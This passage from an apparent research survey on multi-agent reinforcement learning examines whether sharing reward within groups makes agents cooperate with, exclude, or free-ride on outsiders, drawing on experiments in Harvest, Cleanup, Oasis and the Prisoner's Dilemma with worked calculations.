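In Harvest, an inactive agent protects the supply when too many others are picking, which is why the altruists in HarvestPatch could achieve a very high total return with very low equality. The same inactivity in Cleanup leaves waste in the river. Researchers therefore need to know what an idle agent's work would have been worth to a sharing population before they can call the agent a failure.

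### Noise from other agents' rewards

Even an agent that is doing useful work may be unable to see that it is useful. Suppose each agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding an apple at each step, independently of the others. On individual reward, an agent that picks an apple sees its reward go up by 1 and nothing else. On pooled reward, the total also moves with the luck of its n − 1 partners. The standard deviation of what they collect in a step is

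√(0.09(n − 1))

| Agents sharing reward (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the agent's own apple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical variation from partners | 0 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

With twelve agents, random variation in the partners' harvest is as large as the effect of the agent's own apple. Taking the mean instead of the sum doesn't help, because it shrinks both by the same factor. The agent can average the noise away with experience, but the experience it needs grows in proportion to n − 1. Sparing an apple is even harder to learn, because the benefit is spread over many later steps and each one adds noise.

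Hughes and colleagues argue that one reason not to train agents on joint reward is noise: an agent receives spurious reward for things it had no part in, and the problem gets worse as the number of agents increases. They cite earlier work for this claim and do not test it. They also expect agents trained on joint reward to adapt too closely to their particular partners. Wei and colleagues list the same noise as a limitation of their own rule and say that it slows learning.

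An experiment by Hughes and colleagues tests a related problem, the delay between an action and its reward. In Cleanup, they penalized agents for collecting more than the others, and two agents in a group of five then cleaned consistently. When the penalty came later, this benefit disappeared. In Harvest, they penalized agents for collecting less than the others, and the penalized agents learned to fine those who over-harvested. Delaying that penalty also stopped it from working. The experiment shows that agents may fail to learn from a reward that arrives too long after the action that earned it, and the reward for leaving an apple in Harvest arrives late under any of the three rules. Because the experiment varied only timing, it doesn't measure how much damage the noise does by itself.

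### What to expect from a group in between

The foraging model predicts that a small sharing group will deplete an open map and a larger one will hold back, but learning is also noisier in the larger group. The agents that Wei and colleagues trained had only one partner each and still emptied the map, so if a large group failed to conserve, that would not prove that the incentive was missing.

Single agents on individual reward take over walled patches, so a sharing group doing the same is not enough to show that sharing made it territorial. Stronger evidence would be a group member that specializes in guarding. The cleaner on pooled reward kept cleaning because it shared the reward from its partner's apples, and a guard could stay at an entrance for the same reason. The group's members would then differ widely in how many apples they picked, and the group would collect far more than the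 agents outside.

The individual baseline also provides a prediction for zapping. With twelve agents on individual reward, each has eleven rivals. In groups of three, each has two partners and nine outsiders. If agents stop hitting their partners and treat outsiders as before, total hits fall by 2/11, or 18%. In groups of six, they fall by 5/11, or 45%. A larger drop would mean that agents also hit outsiders less than before, while a smaller drop or a rise would mean that they hit outsiders more.

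## The view that sharing moves the conflict to the group's edge

Some researchers expect agents that share reward to become more dangerous to outsiders. Selfish agents can't rely on each other to defend a patch of food or join an attack, because each would rob its partner whenever that raised its own reward. Sharing reward within a group removes the gain from robbing a partner but not the gain from robbing an outsider, and the members can now act together. On this view, conflict over a scarce resource continues between groups, which are larger and better organized than single agents.

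The idea has a history in the study of human evolution. *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025) summarizes an argument about parochial altruism, meaning sacrifice for one's own group combined with hostility toward others. According to this argument, neither trait could have lasted alone, but they could have evolved together because groups that cooperated internally had an advantage in the conflicts that hostility caused.

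*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) makes a similar claim about artificial agents that carry genes. It describes evolution, from an agent's perspective, as a mix of cooperation with its family and competition with unrelated agents. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) predicts that agents with few genes in common will probably learn to attack each other when resources run short.

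*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) gives the clearest example of two learning agents excluding a third. Baker himself treats a lasting team as an achievement, since its members have to resist betraying each other for a quick gain.

### Training with uncertain friends

At the start of each training episode, Baker's program divides the agents into groups at random, including groups of one. It draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for each agent's stake in itself and in every other member of its group, then scales each agent's weights to add up to 1. Agents outside the group get a weight of zero. Agent i's reward is then

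rᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on what agent j collects. The full table of weights, T, is the sharing matrix. Suppose A and B form a group and C is alone:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reward | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B's reward | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A collects 10 units of food and B collects none, A's reward is 6 and B's is 7. B's reward depends more on A's food than on B's own, which can't happen under ordinary group reward, where both weights would be 0.5.

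Each agent sees the matrix's weights only with random noise added, along with how unreliable each reading is. The noise differs between agents, so A may know almost exactly how much it shares with B while B has very little idea. Baker reasons that an agent that can't tell friend from foe has to judge others by how they behave.

After training, Baker tests the agents with reward sharing turned off. Each agent knows that it receives only its own reward, so no agent is rewarded for its partner's results. Any cooperation in the tests comes from what the agents learned during training.

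In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 4 and c = 2, agents trained only on individual reward always defected. Agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a program that always defects. In a three-agent version, they also tended to cooperate with strangers they had only watched cooperate with others, and to defect against strangers they had watched defect.

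This kind of reciprocity gives outsiders a way to earn good treatment, but it never appeared when teammates shared reward almost equally and every agent knew exactly who its teammates were. That version of Baker's training is the closest to ordinary group reward. The result fits the view that group reward creates a hard border, since an agent that is certain who its teammates are has less reason to watch how anyone else behaves.

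### Two agents against a third

In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents look for partners. In each scoring round, an agent picks another agent or sits out. Two agents that pick each other get 2 each. If the choice isn't mutual, the agent that made it loses 2 and the agent it picked gains 1. Sitting out earns nothing.

Suppose Alice and Bob are a pair and Eve has no partner. If Alice and Eve pick each other while Bob still picks Alice, Alice gets 3, Eve gets 2 and Bob loses 2. Alice gets 1 more than she did with Bob, but the total for the three falls from 4 to 3.

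Agents trained on individual reward formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with Baker's method did form pairs, which often lasted for most of the episode. The pairs were more stable when Baker divided agents into separate groups during training than when every agent had some random stake in every other agent's reward.

With five agents, at least one is always left without a partner. It loses nothing by sitting out, and the pairs don't benefit from its isolation. Prisoner's Buddy therefore shows that agents can form lasting teams, but it doesn't show that those teams will harm anyone.

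In Oasis, a simulated physical world, an agent that is left out can die. Three agents start with 20 units of health and lose 1 at each step. A single food source supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, which agents split if they eat together. At each step, an agent can eat, attack a nearby agent for 5 units of damage, or do neither. It earns 1 reward for each step it stays alive. An agent whose health falls below zero dies, loses 100 reward and spends 100 steps stuck at the edge of the map before it can return.

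This food can sustain two agents indefinitely, but not three. If all three ate together peacefully, each would lose 0.1 to 0.3 units of health per step and starve after roughly 70 to 200 steps.

Having an ally also helps in a fight. An agent with full health that isn't eating dies after four steps of attack by one rival, but after two if a pair attacks. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent could hold a territory when it alone had a weapon. In Oasis, every agent can attack, so an ally is much more valuable there.

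The pair also has to stay loyal. Suppose Alice and Bob kill Eve, but Eve badly injures Bob first. When Eve returns at full health, Alice may do better to side with her against Bob. Under individual reward, Alice only has to compare Bob and Eve as allies. If she shared Bob's reward, she would also count the 100 he loses by dying and the roughly 100 steps of reward he misses afterwards.

Agents trained on individual reward died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. Agents trained with Baker's method died less often and earned more on average. When they had trained with uncertainty about who shared reward with whom, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker concludes that two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third away from the food.

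These agents were rewarded individually during the test, but in some training episodes two of them had shared reward while the third was outside the group. Baker's program chooses the possible group sizes with equal probability, so with three agents this happened in a third of training episodes. The coalitions in the test may be a habit carried over from those episodes, or a strategy that also benefits selfish agents once they have discovered it.

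Baker also trained a fixed team of two against a single agent. The pair consistently controlled the food and earned more than the agents in the main experiment. He uses this result to show that better coalitions were possible and that his method had failed to learn them. This is the closest his work comes to testing group reward against a lone outsider, and the outcome is what the border view predicts. But he gives no figures and doesn't report whether the pair killed the outsider or only kept it from the food.

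Counting deaths would hardly distinguish these possibilities. If the pair killed the outsider within a few steps of each return, it would die about ten times in 1,000 steps. If the pair only kept it from eating, it would starve about 20 steps after each return and die about eight times. Either way, the outsider's average reward would be negative while each member of the pair earned 1 per step. The average over all three would still be positive, so a higher average doesn't mean the outsider is better off.

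### Hamilton's rule and the gradual border

Rosseau and colleagues set the weights by genetic similarity instead of at random. Each agent carries a list of genes, and the similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match. An agent's inclusive reward is its own payoff plus everyone else's, each multiplied by the similarity:

rᵢ* = xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all other agents j

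In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads to a simple condition for cooperation. If the partner cooperates, the agent's inclusive reward is (b − c) + h(b − c) for cooperating and b − hc for defecting. If the partner defects, it is −c + hb for cooperating and 0 for defecting. In both cases, cooperating changes the inclusive reward by

hb − c

The agent should therefore cooperate if hb > c, or equivalently if h > c/b.

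This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals make sacrifices for relatives. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) states that a gene for helping should spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the recipient's relatedness to the helper, exceeds the loss to the helper. Some female bees act as guards and subordinate male turkeys defend dominant males, and both behaviours fit the rule. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adapts the rule to engineered systems by basing relatedness on agents' tasks and goals.

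Rosseau and colleagues give the example of two agents with the genes [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0]. Three of the four genes match, so h = 0.75. With b = 5 and c = 1, the first agent's payoffs are:

| | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Inclusive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 5 | −1 | 4.25 |
| Only the first agent cooperates | −1 | 5 | 2.75 |
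| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating adds 2.75 whatever the partner does. If the benefit fell to 1.25, hb would be about 0.94, less than the cost of 1, and the same two relatives would both defect.

The researchers tested the rule on 64 agents, one for every possible combination of six genes with two variants each. At every step, each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with all the others. Agents could recognize each opponent but couldn't see its genes, so they had to learn from reward alone how to treat each one. The researchers kept the cost of cooperating, c, at 1 and tried three values of the benefit, b. Each time, agents cooperated with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and defected on the rest, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the agents were trained on individual reward instead, they all defected.

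The rule also gives the number of opponents on each side of the border:

| c/b | Other agents it should help | Other agents it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 41 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 63 |

As helping requires a larger sacrifice relative to its benefit, agents should treat more of their relatives as outsiders. Under ordinary group reward, the border between teammates and outsiders doesn't move this way, because teammates in effect have a similarity of 1 and outsiders a similarity of 0.

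Groups based on similarity can also overlap, unlike the teams in the experiments of Radke and colleagues, where two agents with a common teammate are always teammates themselves. Rosseau and colleagues describe an agent A that shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. If scarcity limits cooperation to agents with more than half their genes in common, A is allied with both B and C, which are enemies of each other. A might mediate between them, or join one against the other so that at least one ally survives.

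The view that sharing moves conflict to the group's edge is so far a prediction. The researchers plan to test it in a survival game with combat and limited food, but their experiments use only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting means withholding help rather than attacking. Two agents that defect on each other each get 0, the same as if they had never met.

Under the inclusive reward, an attack is worthwhile when G > hD, where G is the attacker's gain and D is the target's loss. Suppose B can gain 3 by taking food worth 10 to its owner. Attacking C is worthwhile because 3 is more than 0.2 × 10 = 2, but attacking A is not, because 3 is less than 0.6 × 10 = 6. As under group reward, an attack that gains the attacker nothing is never worthwhile.

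In a second experiment, agents couldn't recognize their opponents, so each had to treat all of them alike. Agents with the same genes formed communities of eight, and the researchers varied how many of an agent's links ran outside its community. Cooperation was more common when more of the links stayed inside, but any cooperation an agent learned also benefited the outsiders it was linked to. Sharing can therefore lead agents to treat insiders and outsiders differently only if they can tell them apart.

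### Families that can kill

Agents in the simulated world of Abrantes and colleagues can attack one another. At each step, an agent's reward is the sum of its genetic similarity to every living agent, including itself. When it dies, it gets a final reward that depends on how widely its genes survive afterwards. In the simpler of two versions, each agent has only one gene and produces exact copies of itself, so any two agents are either genetically identical or unrelated. A member of a family of ten identical agents gets a reward of 10 per step, however many unrelated agents are alive.

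Five founders with different genes start on a grid of 50 by 50 tiles. Agents eat one unit of food per step and reproduce once they have stored enough. Two hits kill an agent at full health, and the killer takes half the victim's stored food. The program picks an attacker's target at random from its neighbours, but an agent can see which nearby agents are relatives and so avoid attacking when one is beside it.

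The agents first learned that attacking other founders was always worthwhile. As their families grew, they met relatives more often, and violence within families peaked. Then they learned to recognize and spare relatives, which Abrantes and colleagues describe as "selective kindness and selective violence", and lifespans rose to their maximum.

The order of these changes fits poorly with the claim that sharing moves conflict to the group's edge. The agents attacked strangers before they learned to spare their relatives, so conflict with outsiders was there from the beginning. Abrantes and colleagues don't report attacks on strangers separately when describing these stages, so it's unclear whether those attacks increased once families stopped fighting internally.

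The researchers also made no comparison with agents on individual reward, which might have attacked strangers just as often. They did compare two learning methods, and families trained with the researchers' own method quickly drove the others to extinction. But both methods rewarded agents for their families' success, so the difference can't be attributed to sharing.

Abrantes and colleagues tested how recognizing relatives affected the survival of different families. They replaced agents' kinship information with zeros and measured how quickly genetic diversity fell. After about 100 steps, when the world had filled up, diversity fell faster if agents could recognize relatives. A large family has an advantage because its members meet fewer enemies. In a population of 100 with families of 60 and 40, a randomly chosen neighbour is from the other family about 40% of the time for a member of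 the larger family and 61% for a member of the smaller one.

Smaller families therefore disappear sooner when agents recognize relatives. This supports the idea that peace inside a group harms those outside it, but doesn't show that agents attack outsiders more. An agent also sees a zero when its neighbour is a stranger, so the change makes relatives look like strangers. Unless the researchers retrained the agents, the test mainly measures the advantage of sparing relatives.

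In a later stage, some attacks became a form of help. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. When the researchers stopped members of one family from attacking each other, that family ended up smaller. Counting attacks by target would wrongly classify these killings as conflict within the group.

In one simulation, there were also two occasions when less developed families caught up with a more advanced one and disrupted the population. The researchers named these disruptions the First and Second Family Wars. The names refer to changes in population-wide statistics, not a count of attacks between families.

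In the second version of the world, agents have 32 genes and the founders are unrelated. Approaching another agent often leads to an attack, but agents need a partner to reproduce. They eventually seemed to gather in one part of the map when they were ready to reproduce. An outsider in this world is both a competitor and a possible mate, so agents have a reason to tolerate outsiders that they don't have in Oasis.

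Researchers can't use some other platforms to test whether agents learn to spare their teammates. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) describes team games in which the software blocks attacks on teammates and adds a team reward to each agent's own. Every attack on another agent therefore hits an outsider, whatever the agents have learned from sharing reward.

### When there is enough for everyone

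Oasis gives a pair an unusually strong reason to exclude the third agent, because there isn't enough food to keep all three alive. If the food supplied more than 3 units per step, all three could eat and survive, and an attacker would lose a chance to eat. Rosseau and colleagues predict that when resources are plentiful, agents sharing any genes will cooperate and those sharing none will be indifferent to each other.

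Baker used the same kind of training in Harvest and Cleanup. The agents reached high total returns in both games, comparable to those of earlier methods, while agents trained on individual reward did not. Noisy knowledge of the sharing matrix made no difference. These results show that this kind of training, which led to exclusion in Oasis, can also help a whole population when the food supply depends on restraint or cleaning, although total returns can't rule out a coalition.

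More recent work with language models gives some reason to doubt that closed groups do best. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated hunter-gatherers that could share food, hunt together, rob and fight. Prompts told some agents to care only about relatives and treat everyone else as a means to an end. Other agents cared about everyone, or about those who cared about others in return. Across 20 runs, the agents with these broader forms of concern had the most stable survival. This is only indirect evidence about reward sharing, because the agents' values came from prompts and not from learned rewards.

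A resource may also survive despite rivalry between groups. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) analyses a game in which decision-makers representing different populations exploit a common resource. The resource shrinks as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it doesn't run out. The model is mathematical and has no learning agents.

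The foraging model gives a similar result. When every agent belongs to a group of the same size, the model's threshold for sparing an apple, N/n, equals the number of groups. Two hostile groups of six could therefore preserve apples that twelve separate agents would have eaten, as long as neither group takes too many of the apples the other leaves.

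## The view that cooperation inside teams spreads to everyone

In work from 2022 and 2023, Radke and colleagues argue that agents rewarded for their team's results can learn to cooperate with other teams too. They also find that a population divided into teams can earn more than one that shares reward among all its agents. Radke's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (2023), collects these results and reports a largest gain of 33% over full sharing.

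The evidence comes from one research group at the University of Waterloo and mainly from two games. Radke and Tilbury repeated one of the central comparisons in 2023 with newer software, but no independent group appears to have done so.

### Cooperating with other teams

In their 2022 experiments, Radke and colleagues trained 30 agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a million episodes and repeated each setting five times. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. Each agent saw its partner's team number but never saw what that partner did.

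With five teams of six, agents learned almost immediately to cooperate with teammates, whatever the benefit b. With the cost c fixed at 1, they learned to defect against other teams when b was 2 and to cooperate with them when b was 5. When b was 5 or 10, agents in teams of all other sizes also cooperated with outsiders, and the population earned about as much as one in which all agents shared reward.

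If everyone cooperates at b = 5, each agent averages 4 per game, compared with 0.8 if agents cooperate only with teammates, whom they meet in a fifth of their games. A single team could do better still by defecting on outsiders while the other teams kept cooperating. Its members would average 4.8, and everyone else would average 3. The teams in the experiment could have done this but didn't learn to.

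### When cooperating costs more

In the credo study, Radke and colleagues divided 25 agents into five teams of five and tried 21 credos, covering every combination of weights in steps of 0.2. They kept the benefit of cooperating, b, at 5 and varied the cost of cooperating (1, 2 or 3) and the chance of meeting a teammate (6%, 20% or 50%). For each of the nine settings, they recorded cooperation inside and outside the team separately.

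When the cost was lowest and agents had a 20% chance of meeting a teammate, agents rewarded individually defected on everyone, and agents that shared reward across the whole population cooperated with everyone. Agents that shared reward within their group soon cooperated with teammates, and almost all of them also learned to cooperate with outsiders.

Cooperation became less common as the cost rose. Agents on pure group reward learned to cooperate in five of the nine settings. Defection was favoured in eight of the nine by the researchers' own threshold, and in six, with one tie, by the c/b threshold. Both thresholds are for an agent that can't tell teammates from outsiders, so even such an agent should have cooperated in fewer settings than these agents did.

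Some selfishness did less harm when agents put the rest of their weight on their team than when they put it on the whole population. The incentives explain this, at least for cooperation between teammates. The table shows how much weight an agent can put on its own reward before cooperating with a teammate stops being worthwhile:

| Cost of cooperating (c) | Remaining weight on the team | Remaining weight on the whole population |
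|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

An agent that gives a weight of 0.2 to its own reward and 0.8 to its team's has a reason to help teammates at a cost of 1 or 2, but not 3. This fits the researchers' reported drop in cooperation at the highest cost. If the 0.8 goes to the whole population's reward instead, the agent has no reason to help anyone at any of these costs.

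These limits can't explain why agents that put no weight on outsiders' reward help them anyway.

### Why agents help outsiders

Radke and colleagues suggest two causes. Rewards vary less when a team shares them, and games with teammates give agents a strong positive signal for cooperating. They don't test this hypothesis.

Lower variation could stop an agent from noticing that it loses by helping outsiders. In a team of six, its loss shrinks from 1 to a sixth. But the gain from helping a teammate shrinks as well, and an agent that can't tell which action is better should act more or less at random, not favour cooperation.

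Something similar happened in the 2023 study of team size, in which Radke and colleagues ran the same game with two teams, b = 5 and c = 1. In the largest teams, which had 30 members each, agents earned about 2 per game, the same as if they had chosen their actions by flipping a coin. Weak signals can therefore prevent agents from learning to defect, but they don't explain why agents learn to cooperate.

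The push toward cooperation must come from games with teammates, but an agent may cooperate with outsiders partly because of what it learns in those games. Each agent uses one network for all partners, which takes the partner's team number as input and outputs estimates for cooperating and defecting. Because much of the network is common to all inputs, training that raises the estimate for cooperating with teammates can also raise the estimate for cooperating with outsiders.

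If this carry-over were complete, an agent would treat every partner alike. With five equally likely teams, the effects on its team's total reward would be:

| Benefit (b) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with a teammate | +1 | +4 | +9 |
| Cooperating with an outsider | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all partners | −0.6 | 0 | +1 |

The averages roughly match how agents treated outsiders. The agents defected against outsiders at b = 2, where the average is negative, and cooperated with them at b = 5 and b = 10. But carry-over can't have been complete, because at b = 2 the agents still cooperated with their teammates.

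Other results don't fit the averages. When the researchers divided the 30 agents into 15 pairs, an agent met its teammate in only one game out of 15. The pairs still cooperated with outsiders, even though at b = 5 cooperating with everyone lowers the team's total by an average of 0.67 per game, a larger loss than the −0.6 in the table.

The team-size study is an even more extreme case. Agents with one teammate met that teammate in about 3% of their games, yet they still learned to cooperate with outsiders, even though the average effect of cooperating with everyone was about −0.85. Agents without a teammate learned to defect in the same game. Having a teammate clearly mattered, but neither the exact incentive nor a simple average over encounters explains why so few games with a teammate had such a large effect.

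A small initial effect may have grown because all the teams were learning at once. If several teams start to cooperate at about the same time, an agent's cooperative moves coincide with better treatment from outsiders. The agent can't see what its partner did, so it may attribute the improvement to its own moves. This is speculative, but it would explain why a high benefit helps, since each cooperative partner then adds more to the agent's reward.

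One could test directly whether cooperation carries over from teammates to outsiders by giving each agent a separate network for each group. If agents then stopped helping outsiders, their earlier help probably came from using one network for both. Rosseau and colleagues found that agents cooperated with close relatives but still defected on more distant ones, which is some evidence that cooperation doesn't spread automatically.

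### Too many cleaners

In Cleanup, a team can help outsiders without treating them any differently from its own members, because a clean river benefits everyone.

In 2022, Radke and colleagues compared four reward schemes for six agents: no sharing, sharing within three pairs, sharing within two groups of three, and sharing across all six. They ran each version eight times, for 160 million steps. Agents in pairs and in groups of three earned more than agents that shared across all six, and agents on individual reward earned the least. In the individual-reward run they describe, one agent cleaned and the other five relied on its work.

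Full sharing usually led to four cleaners and two pickers, although two of the eight runs ended with three of each. The teams tended to settle on two cleaners and four pickers. Two cleaners were enough to keep the apples growing, so the extra cleaners under full sharing would have been more useful picking apples. The teams kept their advantage when the researchers changed how quickly apples grew and how much waste the river could hold.

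The problem probably begins early in training. Under full sharing, a cleaner receives a sixth of the reward for every apple anyone picks. In the team-size study, Radke and colleagues show that a cleaner is more likely to receive some reward in a given step when more agents share it. If each partner picks an apple in 20% of steps, a cleaner receives some reward in 20% of steps with one partner and in 67% with five. Agents in a large group therefore have many chances to learn that it is worthwhile to be at the river.

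Once two agents have become good at picking apples, the cleaners have little reason to try anything else. In the run that Radke and colleagues describe in the credo study, the two pickers collected about 700 apples each per episode, so every cleaner received a reward of about 0.23 per step without leaving the river. To become a picker, a cleaner would have to walk to the orchard and learn a new skill. Each apple it found would add only a sixth of a point to its reward, which already rose and fell with the two pickers' success. The researchers call this a local minimum, meaning that small changes in behaviour don't lead the group to a better arrangement.

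All six agents have the same reward, so they would all gain if two of the cleaners became pickers. They therefore have the right incentive to make this change but fail to learn it.

A little selfishness was enough to fix it. When agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on everyone's, four of them learned to pick. Groups with a high weight on the team reached the same arrangement. The table shows what one apple adds to an agent's reward, depending on who picks it, and the average return per agent over the last quarter of training:

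| Credo (self, team, population) | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Outsider's apple | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

Pure group reward, (0, 1, 0), was also among the five best credos, all of which earned at least 30% more than full sharing. But the highest return, 305.5, came from agents that put no weight on their team's reward. The results are therefore better evidence for partial sharing than for sharing within teams.

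The returns also look low for the number of apples. In the runs the researchers describe, each of the four pickers collected about 600 apples under both of the credos that produced this arrangement. That should give an average of 400 per agent, but the reported average is about 300. The reported figure covers all eight runs, so returns may have been lower in some of the others. Under full sharing, two pickers with about 700 apples each would give an average of 233, very close to the reported one.

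### Why two agents keep cleaning

The last row of the table shows that free-riding returns when agents are too selfish. When agents gave their own reward a weight of 0.4, only one team had a full-time cleaner. A second agent cleaned part of the time, and the four main pickers collected just over 400 apples each.

The apple counts help explain this. Suppose two agents clean and the four pickers collect 600 apples each. One cleaner considers joining the pickers, which would leave a single cleaner supporting five pickers. If those five then divide X apples equally, whether the agent gains by leaving the river depends on X and its credo:

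| Credo (self, team, population) | Reward while cleaning | Leaving is worthwhile if X is above |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 180 | 900 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 240 | 1,200 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 300 | 1,500 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 320 | 1,850 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 400 | 2,400 |

If a lone cleaner can support between 900 and 1,200 apples, an agent that gives its own reward a weight of 0.2 should stay at the river and one that gives it a weight of 0.4 should leave, which is what happened. The researchers don't report how many apples a lone cleaner could support in these runs, but the number should be below the roughly 1,600 that the agents collected when one cleaned full time and another part time.

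The same calculation shows how group reward helps outsiders. The cleaner stays because its teammate collects 600 apples, and it gives no weight to the apples that other teams collect. Those teams still benefit because the cleaner can't clean the river for its teammate alone. Outsiders benefit in the same way when a group spares apples for itself on an open field.

### The team that doesn't clean

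With three pairs and only two cleaners, one pair never has to clean. Radke and colleagues acknowledge that this pair free-rides on the other two, and they found that rewards were less equal with three pairs than with two groups of three. Each group of three can supply one cleaner and two pickers, so neither group has to clean for the other.

Using 700 apples per picker under full sharing and 600 in the teams, the results under pure group reward would be:

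| | All six share | Three pairs | Two groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per agent | 233 | 600 in one pair, 300 in the others | 400 |
| Equality in reward after sharing | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Equality in apples collected | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

By apples collected, full sharing is the least equal of the three, because two agents pick everything and four pick nothing.

It is less clear whether the pairs that clean earn more than they would under full sharing. In this example they do, with 300 each instead of 233. But the average return over all eight runs was lower than these apple counts imply. If the free-riding pair still earned twice as much per agent as the others, an average of 299.4 would mean about 449 for each of its members and 225 for each of the other agents. The agents that clean would then earn slightly less than the 230.3 that agents earned under full sharing, so the pair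 that never cleans could be getting the whole gain from dividing the population into pairs.

Sending a third agent to the river wouldn't necessarily help. In Radke and Tilbury's repeat experiment, full sharing led to three cleaners and three pickers, and this arrangement again earned significantly less than the pairs with two cleaners. The free-riding pair takes more than its share, but it also collects apples that would otherwise go unpicked.

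### Why larger groups learn less

The repeat experiment used a newer version of the learning software, four runs per condition and twice as much training. Agents on population-wide reward ended with three cleaners instead of four and earned about 264 each. The number of extra cleaners may therefore depend on the software, but population-wide reward produced too many in both versions.

Radke and Tilbury then let agents adjust their own credos. Each agent began with all its weight on the population's reward. Every 96 episodes, a second learning process could shift the agent's weights in steps of 0.2, depending on how much reward it had been receiving. These populations earned about 320 per agent, 21% more than populations that kept full sharing. In the run they describe, one of three cleaners moved some weight to its own reward and its team's, and later became the fourth picker.

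This supports the view that agents under full sharing struggle to learn which of their actions earn reward, which is called the credit assignment problem. Radke and colleagues examined this problem more directly by training one team at a time, with no outsiders. In Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the most per member, with half their members cleaning and half picking. In a team of three, two cleaned and only one picked. In a team of six, three cleaned, and two of them worked on the same stretch of river.

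Crowding may explain some of this decline, since six agents share the same orchard that two did. But it can't explain why six agents earn less as one team than in smaller teams, because the number of agents and the map are the same in both cases.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a much simpler task. An agent had to visit one location to switch on a reward at another, and two other locations did nothing. A lone agent earned 25% of the best possible reward. A pair earned 67%, because one agent could switch on the reward while the other collected it. In larger teams, the agents came to value all their actions almost equally, which suggests they couldn't tell which ones were useful. Teams of two to four agents also did best in Neural MMO, a more complex foraging game.

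Smaller teams therefore have an advantage that the incentives alone would not predict, and outsiders may benefit from it.

### Little to fight over

These experiments provide good evidence that group reward doesn't always make agents hostile to outsiders, but much less evidence about what happens when agents can profit from hostility.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst an agent can do to an outsider is refuse to help, whereas a pair in Oasis had much to gain from removing the third agent.

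Agents in Cleanup can attack each other with a punishing beam, but Radke and colleagues leave it out of their analysis, reporting that agents rarely used it. They don't show whether the few attacks fell mostly on outsiders. The orchard is also open, so a team would struggle to guard it. Outsiders do some of the cleaning too, so a team that drove them all away would have to do that work itself.

Agents in Cleanup also can't deplete the apples by overharvesting, because picking one doesn't slow the growth of the next. The experiments test whether teams will do work that benefits everyone, but not whether they will leave some of a resource uneaten when outsiders may take it.

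Radke and colleagues leave teams of unequal size to future work, so it is unclear whether a large team would treat a small one, or a lone agent, as well as these equal-sized teams treated each other. Neural MMO includes combat, but the researchers used it with only one team on the map, so the agents had no outsiders to attack.

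## The view that outsiders live off the sharing group

Some results suggest that outsiders do better than the agents that share reward, because outsiders can eat what the group spares and leave the cleaning to its members.

Hughes and colleagues found a version of this problem in 2018. Agents penalized for collecting more than others sustained cooperation only if most of the population had the same penalty, and the researchers describe them as "quite exploitable". Agents penalized for collecting less than others could defend themselves. In Harvest, one such agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the others.

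Gao and Ventresca provide the most direct evidence about groups that share reward. In their study, outsiders collect more than the sharers, and one of the sharers appears to retaliate.

### How a network determines whose reward counts

The researchers connect agents in a fixed network, which determines whose rewards each agent adds to its own. They compare three rules for choosing these partners: all of an agent's neighbours, only the neighbours with which it forms a clique (here, three agents that are all linked to one another), or only the neighbours on the shortest path to the most central agent.

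One five-agent network, called House, is a square with a triangle on top. Agents 1, 2 and 4 form the triangle. Agents 0 and 3, at the bottom of the square, have a link to each other and one link each to the triangle, but none of these links completes a second triangle. Under the clique rule, the rewards are therefore:

- Agents 1, 2 and 4: x₁ + x₂ + x₄
- Agent 0: x₀
- Agent 3: x₃

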